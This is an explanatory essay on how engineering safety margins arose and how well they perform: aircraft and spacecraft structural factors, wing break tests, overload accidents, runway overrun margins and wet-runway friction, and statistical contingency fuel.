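In the 1920s, US regulators specified only the load at which an aircraft was allowed to break, typically about 6 *g*, or six times its weight. They set no limit on how pilots could fly it, but assumed that ordinary flying would use about half of that strength, which implied a factor of safety of 2. Test pilots soon came much closer to the breaking load. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 *g* in a fighter designed for 8.5 *g*, a factor of 1.09. Around 1930 another fighter, designed for 12 *g*, reached 9 *g*, a factor of 1.33.

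Tests on that second fighter also measured the loads on its tail, which came to about two thirds of the design load. One report assumed the factor ought to be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and treated the same measurements as support for it. Muller and Schmid comment that nobody could have validated either factor statistically.

The Air Corps began adding 50 per cent to calculated tail loads in 1930, and in March 1934 it made a factor of 1.5 a formal requirement in its design handbook. Shanley's main reason for preferring 1.5 to 2 was that it let pilots use more of the strength their aircraft already had. An aircraft built to break at 6 *g* has a limit of 3 *g* under a factor of 2 and 4 *g* under a factor of 1.5. Aircraft were already flying at two thirds of their breaking load with no apparent damage, so the lower factor imposed no penalty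 on existing designs. Epstein described the number as "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations". The rule-makers had seen aircraft survive a few years of flying with a margin of about this size, but had not calculated how often one would fail.

The factor of 1.5 does not seem to have been derived from the properties of aluminium, although that is a popular explanation. Raju and colleagues repeat it, saying that the common alloy of the time, 17ST, broke at 1.5 times the stress that permanently bent it, so a structure that never bent in service must have had 50 per cent in reserve. But Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, reproduce a table from a 1940 handbook that gives the ratio for ordinary 17ST sheet as 1.72. The alloy with a ratio close to 1.5 was 24ST, which came into use after the Air Corps had adopted the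 factor for tails. Epstein, who was there, said that the new alloy supported the decision but did not cause it.

Engineers agree less about what the factor is for. When an Air Corps branch chief considered lowering it in 1939, his colleagues replied that it allowed for fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis, variations in metal thickness and perhaps enemy shellfire. Zipay and colleagues say it covers loads above the limit, the extra bending that those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design, variable materials or manufacturing mistakes. Raju and colleagues, who also work at NASA, say almost the opposite, that it covers the limits of analysis but not uncertainty about external loads. An engineer who followed both papers could end up relying on the same 50 per cent margin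 to cover both excess loads and errors in the analysis.

The factor of safety is also a poor guide to an aircraft's strength unless the load it multiplies is specified. German regulations once required a factor of 1.8 and American ones only 1.5, but the American rules required very large aircraft to be 4 per cent stronger because they assumed a higher load. In Ebner's comparison, the Germans multiplied a limit of 2 *g* by 1.8 to get 3.6 *g*, while the Americans multiplied 2.5 *g* by 1.5 to get 3.75 *g*.

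### Why spacecraft use 1.4

The spacecraft factor began as an exception for one rocket, the booster for a planned crewed spaceplane called the X-20 Dyna-Soar. Engineers studying the booster at a US Air Force laboratory lowered the factor against breaking to 1.4 to save weight. They paired it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent bending because they were unsure how large pressurised tanks would behave under flight loads and heat. According to Muller and Schmid, the engineers intended both factors for that booster alone. Other programmes cited them as a precedent, and NASA came to accept 1.4 without the 1.1 factor against bending.

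NASA compensated in other ways. According to Zipay and colleagues, it updated software on launch day to reduce ascent loads, restricted flight during re-entry, and used instruments to check its structural models against real flights. In the early 1990s, NASA convened structural engineers from its crewed and robotic programmes to agree on a common minimum safety factor. Both groups chose 1.4 because a lower factor would have saved too little weight to justify the added risk. According to a formula fitted to aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4 per cent of structural weight.

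Zipay and colleagues also provide a simple way to estimate how much a lower factor of safety raises the risk of failure. The method assumes that loads follow a bell curve, that the limit load lies *n* standard deviations above the mean, and that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. The structure then fails when a load exceeds the mean by more than *n* times the factor of safety, measured in standard deviations. If the limit load lies at three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5, and the chance of exceeding it is about 3 in a million. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2, and the chance is about 13 in a million. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 therefore multiplies the risk by about four, provided that the curve describes extreme loads correctly, which is hard to confirm so far from the mean.

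On top of the published factor of 1.4, spacecraft engineers often multiply their early load estimates by an "uncertainty factor", which Larsen and Raju say should start at 1.5 or more and shrink as the design matures. A part designed from the first estimates would have a combined factor of at least 2.1. Larsen and Raju call the practice empirical and arbitrary, and complain that it adds weight that engineers may never be able to remove.

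### Loading a wing until it breaks

A full-scale static test of an airliner goes roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer takes a complete airframe and fixes it inside a steel frame.
2. Technicians attach hydraulic jacks to the wings. Linked beams divide the pull of each jack among many points, so that together they imitate the lift of the air. Thousands of gauges record how much the metal stretches.
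3. The jacks raise the load in stages, and engineers compare the readings with their calculations at each stage.
4. At limit load they hold, release, and check that the structure has returned to its original shape.
5. They raise the load to 1.5 times the limit and hold it for three seconds. If the structure survives, it has passed.
6. The manufacturer may then continue until something breaks, which reveals how much strength was left over.

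Test flights often begin before the ground test is complete. Muller and Schmid report that the US Air Force normally limited early flights to 80 per cent of certain design loads until the ground-test airframe had reached its ultimate load.

In January 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke at about 1.54 times limit load, roughly 3 per cent above the required 1.5. In February 2006, the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in a test at about 1.45 times limit load, roughly 3 per cent below the requirement. Airbus used the measurements to correct its computer model, added about 30 kg of reinforcement to the wing, and showed by analysis that the strengthened wing would reach 1.5. European and American regulators certified the aircraft that December without requiring Airbus to break another wing.

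These results suggest that manufacturers can calculate the strength of a new wing to within a few per cent, at least for a load they have studied closely. An error of that size would use up only a small part of the 50 per cent margin. The A380 that failed its test would still have survived a load 45 per cent above anything its designers expected. But there were only two tests, each of a new airframe under one carefully chosen load. They provide no information about a corroded or badly assembled wing, or about a load that nobody thought to apply.

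Some spacecraft engineers have used a larger safety factor as a substitute for testing. Zipay and colleagues traced the widespread habit of using 2.0 for untested structures to several separate decisions, including an early agreement about modifications to payloads that had already passed a full test. The other factors used for untested parts were 2.6 at one NASA centre and 3.0 for the launch shroud of the Skylab space station. Zipay and colleagues reject the habit because designing for twice the load does not correct a mistake about how the load travels through the structure or stop a brittle part from shattering.

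### Loads beyond the limit in service

Airliners have exceeded their limit loads, but rarely. Zipay and colleagues list seven that broke up or crashed between 1963 and 1991, six of them in storms or severe turbulence. They include a BOAC Boeing 707 that met a gust "considerably in excess of the design limit" over Gotemba, Japan, in 1966, and a Fokker F28 that flew into a tornado near Rotterdam in 1981.

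Some aircraft have survived steep dives. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over twice and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. It lost part of its right wing's leading edge but landed with no deaths. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 became disoriented after an engine failed, and the aircraft dived through cloud, reaching up to 5 *g*. That is twice the usual limit for a heavy airliner and a third more than the ultimate load. The load on the wing also depends on the aircraft's weight at the time, so it may have been lower than the figure implies.

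The factor probably saved some of these aircraft. The two lists are not enough to work out how often it does so, because they contain only dramatic cases and most entries omit the load that the structure reached. An airliner that met 1.2 times its limit load and landed normally would be the clearest success for the margin, but also the least likely to be listed.

The Apollo 15 spacecraft lost one of its parachutes and hit the water at 10 metres a second instead of 8.5, which increased the energy of the impact by almost 40 per cent, and the crew survived. On the first Space Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from the ignition of the boosters arrived at a frequency that made the vehicle flex, and it buckled a strut. NASA replaced the strut and used water to suppress the wave on later flights, rather than relying on a larger safety factor.

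American Airlines flight 587 is the best-documented case of a load exceeding an aircraft's ultimate load. On 12 November 2001 the Airbus A300 took off from New York and flew into the wake of a Boeing 747. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard to one side and then the other, several times within a few seconds. The aircraft swung sideways until its fin broke off, then crashed, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2004 that the fin broke at about twice its limit load.

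The fin was therefore about a third stronger than the rules required. The mistake was in how the limit load was defined. Designers had to calculate it for a pilot who pushes the rudder fully to one side and then returns it to neutral. If the pilot instead reverses the rudder while the aircraft is still swinging, the force from the rudder adds to the force from the sideways airflow, and each further reversal can increase the total. Applying a factor of 1.5 to the load from a single push did not ensure that the fin could withstand repeated reversals.

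The investigators also found that many pilots misunderstood *manoeuvring speed*. Below this published speed, the aircraft was guaranteed to withstand only the control movements that its designers had assumed, but these pilots believed that they could move the controls in any way without breaking it. This gave them false assurance about the error that the margin did not cover. The board recommended better training and new design standards for rudder controls. In 2022 the FAA added rudder reversals to the loads that new designs must withstand, but kept the factor at 1.5.

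### How much of the safety comes from the factor

Airliners almost never crash because of structural failure. In *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes*, Acar, Kale and colleagues (2006) tried to separate the contribution of the safety factor of 1.5 from that of other protections. They estimated that the factor alone corresponds to a chance of failure of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, while the record for transport aircraft is about 1 in 100 million per flight. They examined two other protections that might help explain the gap: conservative values for the strength of materials, and certification tests.

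Samples of the same alloy vary in strength. Where the failure of a single part would be disastrous, Pilotfriend's *Sec. 25.613*, a copy of the US rule, requires designers to assume a strength that 99 per cent of the material will exceed, with 95 per cent confidence. For parts with a backup, the usual figure is 90 per cent. Most parts are therefore stronger than the calculation assumes, even before designers apply the safety factor.

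Acar, Kale and Haftka, in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, distinguish variability, such as differences in the metal, from errors, such as a wrong prediction of stress. Variability affects each aircraft separately, but a wrong prediction makes every copy of the design weak in the same place. A certification test can therefore reveal the error by breaking one copy.

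An example with invented numbers shows how the protections combine. Suppose the highest load in an aircraft's life is typically equal to the limit load, with a log-spread of 0.10. The strength of the metal has a spread of 0.08, and the error in the stress calculation has a spread of 0.15. The overrun formula for lognormal errors then gives these results, if designs that fail the test never enter service:

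| Protection | Chance of failure in an aircraft's life |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 alone | 1 in 50 |
| Factor and 99 per cent material values | about 1 in 740 |
| Factor, material values and one test to 1.5 times limit load | about 1 in 9,000 |

In this example, the material values cut the risk about fifteenfold, and the test cuts it a further twelvefold. Without the test, the designers would have to raise the factor from 1.5 to about 1.72 to get the same benefit, and the aircraft would carry the extra weight on every flight. Reducing the error in the stress calculation by a third, without testing, would reduce the risk nearly as much. The exact figures depend on the invented spreads, but a factor that looks inadequate on its own can clearly be part of a safe system.

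Acar and colleagues compare two failure rates that may cover different periods. Their figure for the service record, 1 in 100 million, is per flight, while a limit load is the highest load expected over an aircraft's lifetime. Over the 75,000 flights that Larsen and Raju give as a design life, the per-flight figure becomes roughly 1 in 1,300. If the range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 predicted from the safety factor alone also refers to a lifetime, the real record is between 1.3 and 13 times better than predicted, far less than the many thousandfold difference that the raw numbers suggest.

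### Fatigue and inspection

A static test also cannot reproduce thirty years of flying. ASCE's *Can structural health monitoring ensure the safety of aging aircraft* (2023) names corrosion and fatigue as the typical causes of structural failure. Both reduce the strength of a part while its official factor of safety stays at 1.5. The US Congress responded in 1991 with a law requiring airlines to keep ageing aircraft airworthy and submit certain ones to FAA inspections.

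Designers also assume that cracks will exist. Under *damage tolerance*, the approach Muller and Schmid describe, either other parts of the structure must be able to take over the load when one fails, or cracks must grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. *Structural risk analysis* goes further by estimating how the chance of failure changes as an aircraft ages. According to *Probabilistic Fail-Safe structural risk analyses* (2020), a report from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the analysis accounts for initial flaw size, inspection quality, crack growth rate and variation in loads. It is mandatory for new military aircraft.

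These protections make the airline record weak evidence for the 1.5 factor itself. Every large airliner has the factor, conservative material values, tests and inspections, so there is no group of otherwise similar aircraft without the factor to compare them with. Spacecraft have a lower factor, but Larsen and Raju point out that crews can rarely inspect or repair a spacecraft after launch, and that its loads are harder to predict. Any of these differences could explain a difference in failure rates between spacecraft and airliners.

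Proving a strength margin can make a later fatigue test misleading. The manufacturer of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, tested a section of the cabin for fatigue by pressurising and depressurising it thousands of times. But engineers had already put the same section under twice its normal pressure to prove its strength. The overload stretched the metal at the corners of the openings and left it compressed afterwards, which slowed the growth of cracks. The test section lasted well over 10,000 cycles, but two Comets in airline service broke up in 1954 after about 1,300 and 900 flights.

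## Landing distance: simulations, flight recorders and wet runways

*Running out of runway* (van Es, 2005), a study by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, reports 400 overrun accidents in about 796 million commercial aircraft landings between 1970 and 2004. Many aircraft carry recorders that show how fast they touched down and how hard they braked. Researchers can therefore compare overruns with many ordinary landings, which gives them much more evidence than a handful of broken wings.

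### Planning factors and the arrival margin

An airline applies the *dispatch factor* of 1.67 (about 1.92 if the runway is forecast to be wet) before take-off and the 15 per cent margin before landing. The second check is there in case the forecast used in the first was wrong.

The factor of 1.67 dates from the 1940s. *Safety Assessment of Landing Performance Factors of Business Type of Aircraft* (van Es and van Eekeren, 2014) reports that two aircraft of the same model could then differ significantly in performance, and that nobody could accurately forecast the weather at the destination. Engineers and forecasters have largely solved both problems, but regulators kept the factor, which now allows for the difference between test flights and ordinary landings. The reasons given for the 1.5 factor for aircraft structures have also changed more than the factor itself.

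The United States had no standard margin for the arrival check when a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed in snow at Chicago Midway on 8 December 2005. Pilots who had landed earlier reported braking that ranged from fair to poor. The crew's onboard computer calculated that, with prompt use of reverse thrust, the aircraft would stop about 170 m before the end of the runway if braking was fair and about 12 m before it if braking was poor. The crew did not get the reversers working until about 18 seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran through the airport fence onto a road and hit a car, killing a six-year-old boy.

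A 15 per cent margin would have prevented this accident by requiring the crew to land somewhere else, rather than by making up for the late reverse thrust. The crew had about 1,775 m of runway, and with the margin they would have needed about 1,845 m for fair braking and over 2,000 m for poor braking.

The FAA then reviewed airlines' practices and reported in its 2006 alert that about half of the operators it surveyed had no policy for checking the landing distance on arrival, even when conditions had worsened since departure. Many of those that did check added no margin, and some used data that gave shorter distances than the manufacturer's own. The FAA recommended 15 per cent as the minimum acceptable margin for normal operations. The survey findings are good reasons for an arrival check and a margin, but they do not explain why the margin should be 15 per cent rather than 10 or 30.

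### Simulating millions of landings

NLR tested the larger dispatch factor with a simulation. Its customer was the European Business Aviation Association, a trade body that wanted permission for its members to use shorter runways. Some American business operators could already plan to stop within 80 per cent of the runway instead of 60 per cent, which lowers the factor from 1.67 to 1.25. An advisory committee had asked the FAA for 85 per cent, but the FAA allowed 80. Van Es and van Eekeren knew of no formal quantitative assessment behind that choice.

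The simulations covered three business jets of different sizes and a 14-passenger turboprop. For each landing, the model picked a runway length based on how often that kind of aircraft used each European airport. It discarded the landing if the runway was too short under the dispatch rule. Otherwise it drew random values for the wind, the runway surface, the approach speed, the height over the start of the runway, how long the aircraft floated, and how quickly the pilot braked. Most of these distributions came from flight recorders on business aircraft. The model then calculated the landing distance and compared it with the runway length. Most simulations used more than 350 million landings, because overruns are so rare that a small sample would contain hardly any.

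The researchers first calculated the chance of an overrun under the traditional rule, which limits jets to 60 per cent of the runway and turboprops to 70 per cent. They then added precautions one after another and searched for the share of the runway that kept that chance the same.

| Precautions | 13–19-passenger jet | 9–12-passenger jet | 6–8-passenger jet | 14-passenger turboprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
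| None (traditional rule) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| No landings on contaminated runways | 69% | 72% | 68% | 71% |
| Also no tailwind landings | 71% | 74% | 71% | 72% |
| Also reverse thrust on every landing | 72% | 78% | Not fitted | 78% |
| Also fewer unstable approaches and less floating | 78% | 82% | 74% | 81% |

*Contaminated* runways have standing water, slush, snow or ice on them. For the jets, avoiding these runways accounts for around half the total gain. Much of the 1.67 factor therefore seems to protect against slippery runways, and an operator that refuses to land on them needs a smaller factor.

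With every precaution in place, two of the four aircraft could use 80 per cent of the runway and be as safe as under the old rule. The largest jet could use 78 per cent and the smallest only 74 per cent, which is a factor of 1.35. If the smallest has a flight-manual distance of 1,000 m, it needs 1,351 m of runway to be that safe, but the American factor would require only 1,250 m.

The simulation compares each new factor with the old one, so it cannot show whether the old one was safe enough. The effects of some precautions on crews are estimated from engineering judgement and airline experience. Business crews would have to land about as precisely as airline crews, but their flight data showed unstable approaches on 4 to 14 per cent of flights, compared with 1 to 8 per cent for airlines. Crews abandoned only 1 or 2 per cent of those approaches. Van Es and van Eekeren recommended training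 and routine monitoring of flight data, and warned that an instruction in a manual would not be enough.

The simulation also assumed that the brakes and other stopping devices worked and that the weather on arrival matched the forecast. The researchers expected the weather assumption to cause little error, because conditions might turn out better or worse than forecast. But those errors cancel out only in the average landing distance, not in the number of overruns. Unexpectedly slippery runways can cause overruns, while unexpectedly dry ones prevent very few, because nearly all of those aircraft would have stopped anyway. The simulation therefore probably understates the danger in situations like the one at Midway.

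A smaller factor raised the turboprop's overrun risk the least, because it seldom flew to airports with short runways. This also helps explain why a clean record is weak evidence of the size of a margin. Moving from 60 to 80 per cent would let the jets use about 15 per cent more European runways on average, but one of the two common turboprops would gain 2.3 per cent and the other none.

### Thirty-five years of overruns

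In van Es's earlier study, the worldwide rate of overrun accidents fell from 0.70 per million landings in 1970–74 to 0.25 in 2000–04. The dispatch factor did not change during that time, and the FAA's arrival margin came two years after the data end, so neither can explain the improvement.

Van Es thought that better brakes, a better understanding of runway friction and safety campaigns were the most likely causes of the decline in overruns, but acknowledged that it was difficult to say exactly what had caused it. Early anti-skid systems achieved about 60 per cent of the best possible braking, while those of the 1970s consistently achieved over 90 per cent. Automatic brakes arrived in the same decade, and by 2004 crews used them in nearly half of all landings. Airports also began to cut grooves in runways to drain water. However, overruns made up 14 per cent of all approach and landing accidents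 at the beginning of the period and 13 per cent at the end, so they declined about as quickly as other landing accidents. This suggests that flying became safer in general, not only that aircraft became better at stopping.

He also estimated how much various conditions raise the risk, by comparing how common they were in accidents and in ordinary landings:

| Condition | Overrun risk compared with landings without it |
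|---|---|
| Touchdown far along the runway | 55 times |
| Excess approach speed | 38 times |
| Too high on approach | 26 times |
| Snow, ice or slush (compared with dry) | 14 times |
| Wet or flooded runway (compared with dry) | 10 times |
| Tailwind of 5 knots or more | 5 times |

These figures are rough because the data on ordinary approaches came from a limited number of airlines, and van Es used hourly rainfall records to estimate how often runways were wet. The conditions also overlap, since an aircraft that comes in high and fast often touches down late. Even so, a tenfold difference in risk between wet and dry runways is large compared with the 15 per cent of extra length the dispatch rule adds for a wet forecast. If the rule were calibrated to make wet and dry landings equally safe, the two risks would be much closer.

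A single deviation can use up nearly all of the arrival margin. By van Es's figures, an aircraft that crosses the start of the runway 30 feet too high on a normal glide path needs about 700 feet (213 m) more to land. The 15 per cent margin on a 1,500 m landing is 225 m. Van Es also cites unpublished flight data in which the standard deviation of the touchdown point was about 2.3 times as large in manual landings as in automatic ones. A calibrated margin could therefore allow less distance for touchdown errors in automatic landings, but the fixed margin is the same for both.

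### Measuring friction from a flight recorder

Investigators can use flight recorder data to work out how slippery a wet runway was when an aircraft ran off it, even though the water has usually drained away by the time they arrive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) developed a technique for this after a business jet crashed at Owatonna, Minnesota, in 2008, while its crew was trying to take off again from a wet runway.

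Investigators can multiply the deceleration from the flight recorder by the aircraft's mass to get the total force that slowed it. They then subtract reverse thrust and air resistance, which on a level runway leaves the braking force from the tyres. Dividing this force by the load on the wheels, which is the aircraft's weight minus any lift, gives the *wheel braking friction coefficient*. A lower coefficient means a more slippery runway.

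In an example with invented forces, an aircraft weighs 600 kilonewtons (about 61 tonnes) and has slowed to 60 knots. The total slowing force is 120 kilonewtons. Reverse thrust provides 20 of this and air resistance 10, so the tyres provide the other 90. The wings still carry 20 kilonewtons of the weight, which leaves 580 on the wheels. The braking coefficient is the tyres' slowing force divided by the load on the wheels, which is 90/580, or about 0.16.

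Investigators compare this figure with the one used to calculate landing distances. NTSB's *Accounting for the Progressive Decrease in Runway Friction* (2026) gives the maximum coefficient for a smooth wet runway as 0.30 at 60 knots, for tyres at a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. The rule assumes that a modern anti-skid system achieves 80 per cent of the maximum braking, so the standard value is 0.24. At that value, the tyres in the example would provide about 139 kilonewtons and the total would be about 169, so the aircraft is slowing at only 71 per cent of the expected rate.

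The NTSB used this technique on 11 wet-runway overruns between 2008 and 2022. In 10 of them, friction was lower than the standard value. The board calls the shortfall substantial but doesn't give a percentage for each landing. It attributed nine of the shortfalls mainly to moderate or heavy rain and the depth of water on the runway, and the tenth runway was partly covered in slush. Investigators named low friction as a cause or contributing factor in 8 of the 11 overruns, and they named operational errors, such as a late touchdown or excessive speed, in all 11. A margin for such landings has to cover a slippery runway and an imperfect landing together.

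*Slippery When Wet* (O'Callaghan, 2016), an earlier paper by an NTSB engineer, found friction well below the standard models in a number of overruns and argued for lower values. The shortfall is bias or model error rather than scatter. The standard formula accounts for speed and tyre pressure but omits water depth, runway texture, rubber deposits and tyre wear.

The way airports report runway conditions makes the problem worse. They use a code from 6 for a dry runway to 0 for one that is too slippery to use. A runway with up to 3 mm of water is normally a 5, and one with more is a 2. At 120 knots, with the same tyre pressure and anti-skid system as before, the assumed friction drops from about 0.14 to 0.05 as soon as the water passes 3 mm, although actual friction falls gradually as the water gets deeper. Airports generally do not measure the depth, so crews assume a 5 for nearly every wet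 runway unless another pilot has reported poor braking. None of the crews in the 11 overruns had information that would have led them to assume a lower code.

The NTSB studied overruns rather than ordinary landings, so its results show that the standard value can be much too high, but not how often it is. Suppose aircraft make a million wet landings, 1 per cent of them on runways much more slippery than the standard value assumes. If 1 in 1,000 landings on the slippery runways ends in an overrun, and about 1 in a million of the others, there will be about 11 overruns, 10 of them on the slippery runways. If instead half of the landings are on slippery runways, but only 1 in 50,000 of those ends in an overrun, compared with 1 in 500,000 of the others, the result is the same. Investigators who saw only the overruns could not tell whether the standard value was wrong for 1 per cent of wet landings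 or for half of them.

Recordings of ordinary landings on wet runways could settle this if crews braked hard enough to test the surface. Most crews do not need to, and gentle braking shows only that the runway provided at least as much friction as they used. In a white paper, the FAA (2019) agreed that the NTSB had made a strong case for studying operational landing data, and noted that friction can vary significantly even for the same type and depth of water or snow.

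### How far 15 per cent goes on a wet runway

In 2015, the FAA warned airlines that the 15 per cent margin might be inadequate on some wet runways. Recent overruns had indicated that an aircraft could need 30 to 40 per cent more stopping distance on a runway that was very wet but not flooded. The agency repeated the warning in July 2019, four months after issuing a separate alert on arrival checks.

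The 30 or 40 per cent and the 15 per cent probably apply to different distances, so comparing them directly may mislead. The 15 per cent margin is calculated on the whole landing distance, including the part in the air, which water on the runway does not lengthen. The FAA's warning of 30 or 40 per cent is about *stopping* distance and is based on braking measurements, so it most naturally refers to the run along the ground. The FAA did not say explicitly which distance it meant, however, and some readers may have applied the percentage to the whole landing.

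The difference matters for the aircraft in the first section's example, which had a flight-manual distance of 1,100 m and a realistic distance of 1,500 m. Suppose the 1,500 m is for a wet runway and consists of 500 m for the air segment and transition and 1,000 m of braking. The arrival margin then requires 1,725 m of runway, and the dispatch factor for a wet forecast requires about 2,108 m.

| What grows by 30 to 40 per cent | True landing distance | On a 1,725 m runway | On a 2,108 m runway |
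|---|---|---|---|
| Braking run only | 1,800–1,900 m | Overruns by 75–175 m | Stops with 208–308 m left |
| Whole landing | 1,950–2,100 m | Overruns by 225–375 m | Stops with 8–158 m left |

The 15 per cent margin is too small on either reading. Even if only the braking run grows, the margin covers a 30 per cent increase only when braking is at most half of the landing distance, and here it is two thirds. The larger dispatch factor is enough in every case, but it applies only if the airline expected a wet runway. If the forecast was dry, the factor of 1.67 requires only 1,833 m, which is enough for a 30 per cent increase in the braking run, with 33 m to spare, but not for a 40 per cent increase.

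A margin that fails to prevent an overrun can still make it much less serious. If only the braking run has grown, and the aircraft starts braking at 65 metres a second and slows at a steady rate, it leaves the 1,725 m runway at 16 to 23 metres a second. Without the margin, on a 1,500 m runway, it would leave at 31 to 35 metres a second. The margin removes between 56 and 75 per cent of the aircraft's kinetic energy as it leaves the runway, a benefit that a count of overruns would miss.

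The FAA suggested that crews landing on runways known to become slippery when very wet either calculate the distance for medium braking instead of good, or add a larger margin. The first option fits the error better because it lengthens only the braking run, whereas a larger margin multiplies the whole landing distance. But both options depend on the crew knowing that the runway is more slippery than its code indicates.

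### The Christchurch near-overrun

Shortly after midnight on 12 May 2015, a Virgin Australia Boeing 737 landed at Christchurch, New Zealand, and stopped about 5 m from the end of the runway. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Reduced braking effectiveness during landing involving Boeing 737-800, VH-VOP* (2018) describes a mistake about the runway surface and doubts about the 15 per cent margin.

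The crew had prepared for a longer runway. About half an hour before landing, the wind shifted and air traffic control gave them a shorter one while they were steering around bad weather. A controller told them the runway was wet with light rain. They remembered the rain but came to believe the runway was only damp. A pilot who had taken off a little earlier had described it as damp over the radio, and on the approach, the surface did not look shiny enough to the captain to be wet.

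That distinction mattered because the airline treated a damp runway as dry. Until a few months earlier it had treated damp runways as wet, and no regulation specified which was correct. On a dry runway, the aircraft could land at up to about 68 tonnes, well above its expected 60. The crew knew that on a wet runway it would be about 1 tonne too heavy. An Airbus crew also flying to Christchurch decided that rain on a runway reported as dry made it wet, found that they could not land there, and diverted to Wellington.

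The 737 touched down in the right place, and the crew used full reverse thrust and automatic brakes. The aircraft slowed as expected until it crossed another runway, then seemed to slide. The crew braked hard manually and kept the reversers on for longer than usual. The captain noticed much more water on that part of the runway than at the start. The manufacturer later found from the flight recorder that there had been a 5-knot tailwind, although the controller had reported calm air.

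The crew misjudged the runway surface and so used the dry-runway figures in their calculation. Had they used the wet-runway figures, the existing rules would have prohibited them from landing there at that weight. The 15 per cent margin on the dry distance was not meant to cover the difference between dry and wet, so the near-overrun alone does not prove that the margin is too small for a crew who identify the surface correctly.

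The right calculation might still not have been enough. The aircraft was less than 2 per cent over the wet limit by the crew's estimate, and a slightly lighter aircraft would have met the same tailwind and water. A 15 per cent margin should leave about 13 per cent of the runway unused, and this aircraft had almost none left. But part of that difference may be because the crew set the automatic brakes to medium, which they might not have done for a wet runway. The ATSB thought the surface on the later part of the runway had very likely reduced the braking, and agreed with the FAA that 15 per cent may be inadequate in some conditions.

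In 2020, Australia began to treat the 15 per cent margin as a minimum. An airline can still add exactly 15 per cent every time, so the change matters only if somebody decides when to add more. At Christchurch, the crew would have had to make that decision within minutes, at night, about a runway they believed was nearly dry.

### Changes since 2023

In August 2023, the FAA replaced its July 2019 alert with broader guidance on landing performance. According to the NTSB, the FAA acknowledges in the guidance that the standard friction method can underestimate landing distances on wet runways. The FAA did not correct this bias in the calculation, but it advised pilots to watch for moderate or heavy rain and to check how old the latest braking report is.

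In May 2026, the NTSB asked the FAA to correct the calculation by lowering the runway code as rain gets heavier. It also asked the FAA to add new categories of rain to weather reports and then use them in the code. In American weather reports, "heavy" currently means any rain above 0.30 inches an hour. When a business jet overran the runway at Sugar Land, Texas, in 2016, rain was falling at 4.2 to 6.0 inches an hour, up to 20 times that threshold. The board thinks pilots should not try to land in conditions like those.

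The board's illustrative scale gives a code of 5 only for rain of up to 0.1 inches an hour. The code falls to 3 above 0.3 inches, to 1 above 1 inch, and to 0 above 2 inches. All ten of the overruns in rain would have had a code below 5. In one of them, at Burbank, California, in 2018, rain was falling at 1 inch an hour. The scale would have rated that runway a 2, which usually means medium to poor braking, but the tyres still achieved at least the standard friction, so rainfall alone is an imperfect guide. The board suggests an allowance for runways with grooves, which drain better. Data from ordinary landings could show how many false warnings the scale would produce.

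This approach keeps the 15 per cent margin but applies it to a more realistic distance. A larger fixed margin would also have covered some of the shortfall. However, it would have required extra runway in light rain, when the standard value may be accurate, and would still have been too small in a downpour. The FAA replied that it would carefully consider the recommendations (Insurance Journal, 2026).

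Comparing overruns before and after 2006 would be the most direct test of the arrival margin, but the result would be hard to interpret. The worldwide accident rate had already fallen from 0.43 to 0.25 per million landings between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, so a further fall after 2006 might only continue that trend. Overrun accidents are also rare. Van Es counted 61 in North America in 35 years, or about 17 per decade. If the margin prevented a quarter of them, the next decade would have about 13. A count of 17 can easily vary by 4 by chance, so the accident statistics might not clearly show the margin's effect.

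## Fuel, project cost and spacecraft mass: fixed percentages against past records

Fuel, construction costs and spacecraft mass are easier to study than runway overruns because somebody usually records both the planned and actual figures, even when nothing goes wrong.

### Contingency fuel

An airliner normally carries the planned trip fuel, contingency fuel, fuel to reach an alternate airport, and a final reserve. A flight that uses up its contingency fuel, perhaps because of a strong headwind or a detour around a storm, has overrun its margin but still has fuel left.

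The basic European rule, quoted in OPSGROUP's *The New EASA Fuel Policy*, sets contingency fuel at 5 per cent of trip fuel or five minutes of holding fuel, whichever is more. A flight expected to burn 20 tonnes carries an extra tonne, however predictable its route is.

The statistical alternative relies on an airline's own records for each combination of aircraft and city pair, and the UK CAA requires two years of them first. In its rule, EASA asks only for "appropriate statistical coverage". The UK CAA's guidance, which follows the European scheme, gives these levels as an example:

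| Flight | Contingency fuel |
|---|---|
| Under two hours | Covers 99% of deviations, plus 3% of trip fuel |
| Over two hours, no suitable airport en route | Covers 99% of deviations, plus 3% of trip fuel |
| Over two hours, suitable airport en route | Covers 99% of deviations |
| As above, with two usable runways and good enough weather at the destination | Covers 90% of deviations |

At 90 per cent coverage, one flight in ten will burn more than its trip and contingency fuel combined. The guidance allows this only when the crew has somewhere to land on the way and a second runway if the first one closes. The size of the margin therefore depends on the consequences of an overrun as well as its likelihood.

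Suppose two routes each need 20 tonnes of trip fuel, and the deviations from plan follow a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation is 1 per cent of trip fuel on the steady route and 4 per cent on the erratic one. Covering 99 per cent of flights takes about 470 kg of extra fuel on the steady route and 1,860 kg on the erratic one. A fixed margin of one tonne is about twice what the steady route needs, but about one flight in nine on the erratic route would exceed it.

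Fuel estimates can also be more biased on some routes than on others. Aircraft IT's *Optimizing statistical contingency fuel at Lufthansa Cargo* charts two years of differences between planned and actual trip fuel. Flights on some city pairs tended to burn more than planned, which uses up part of a 5 per cent margin.

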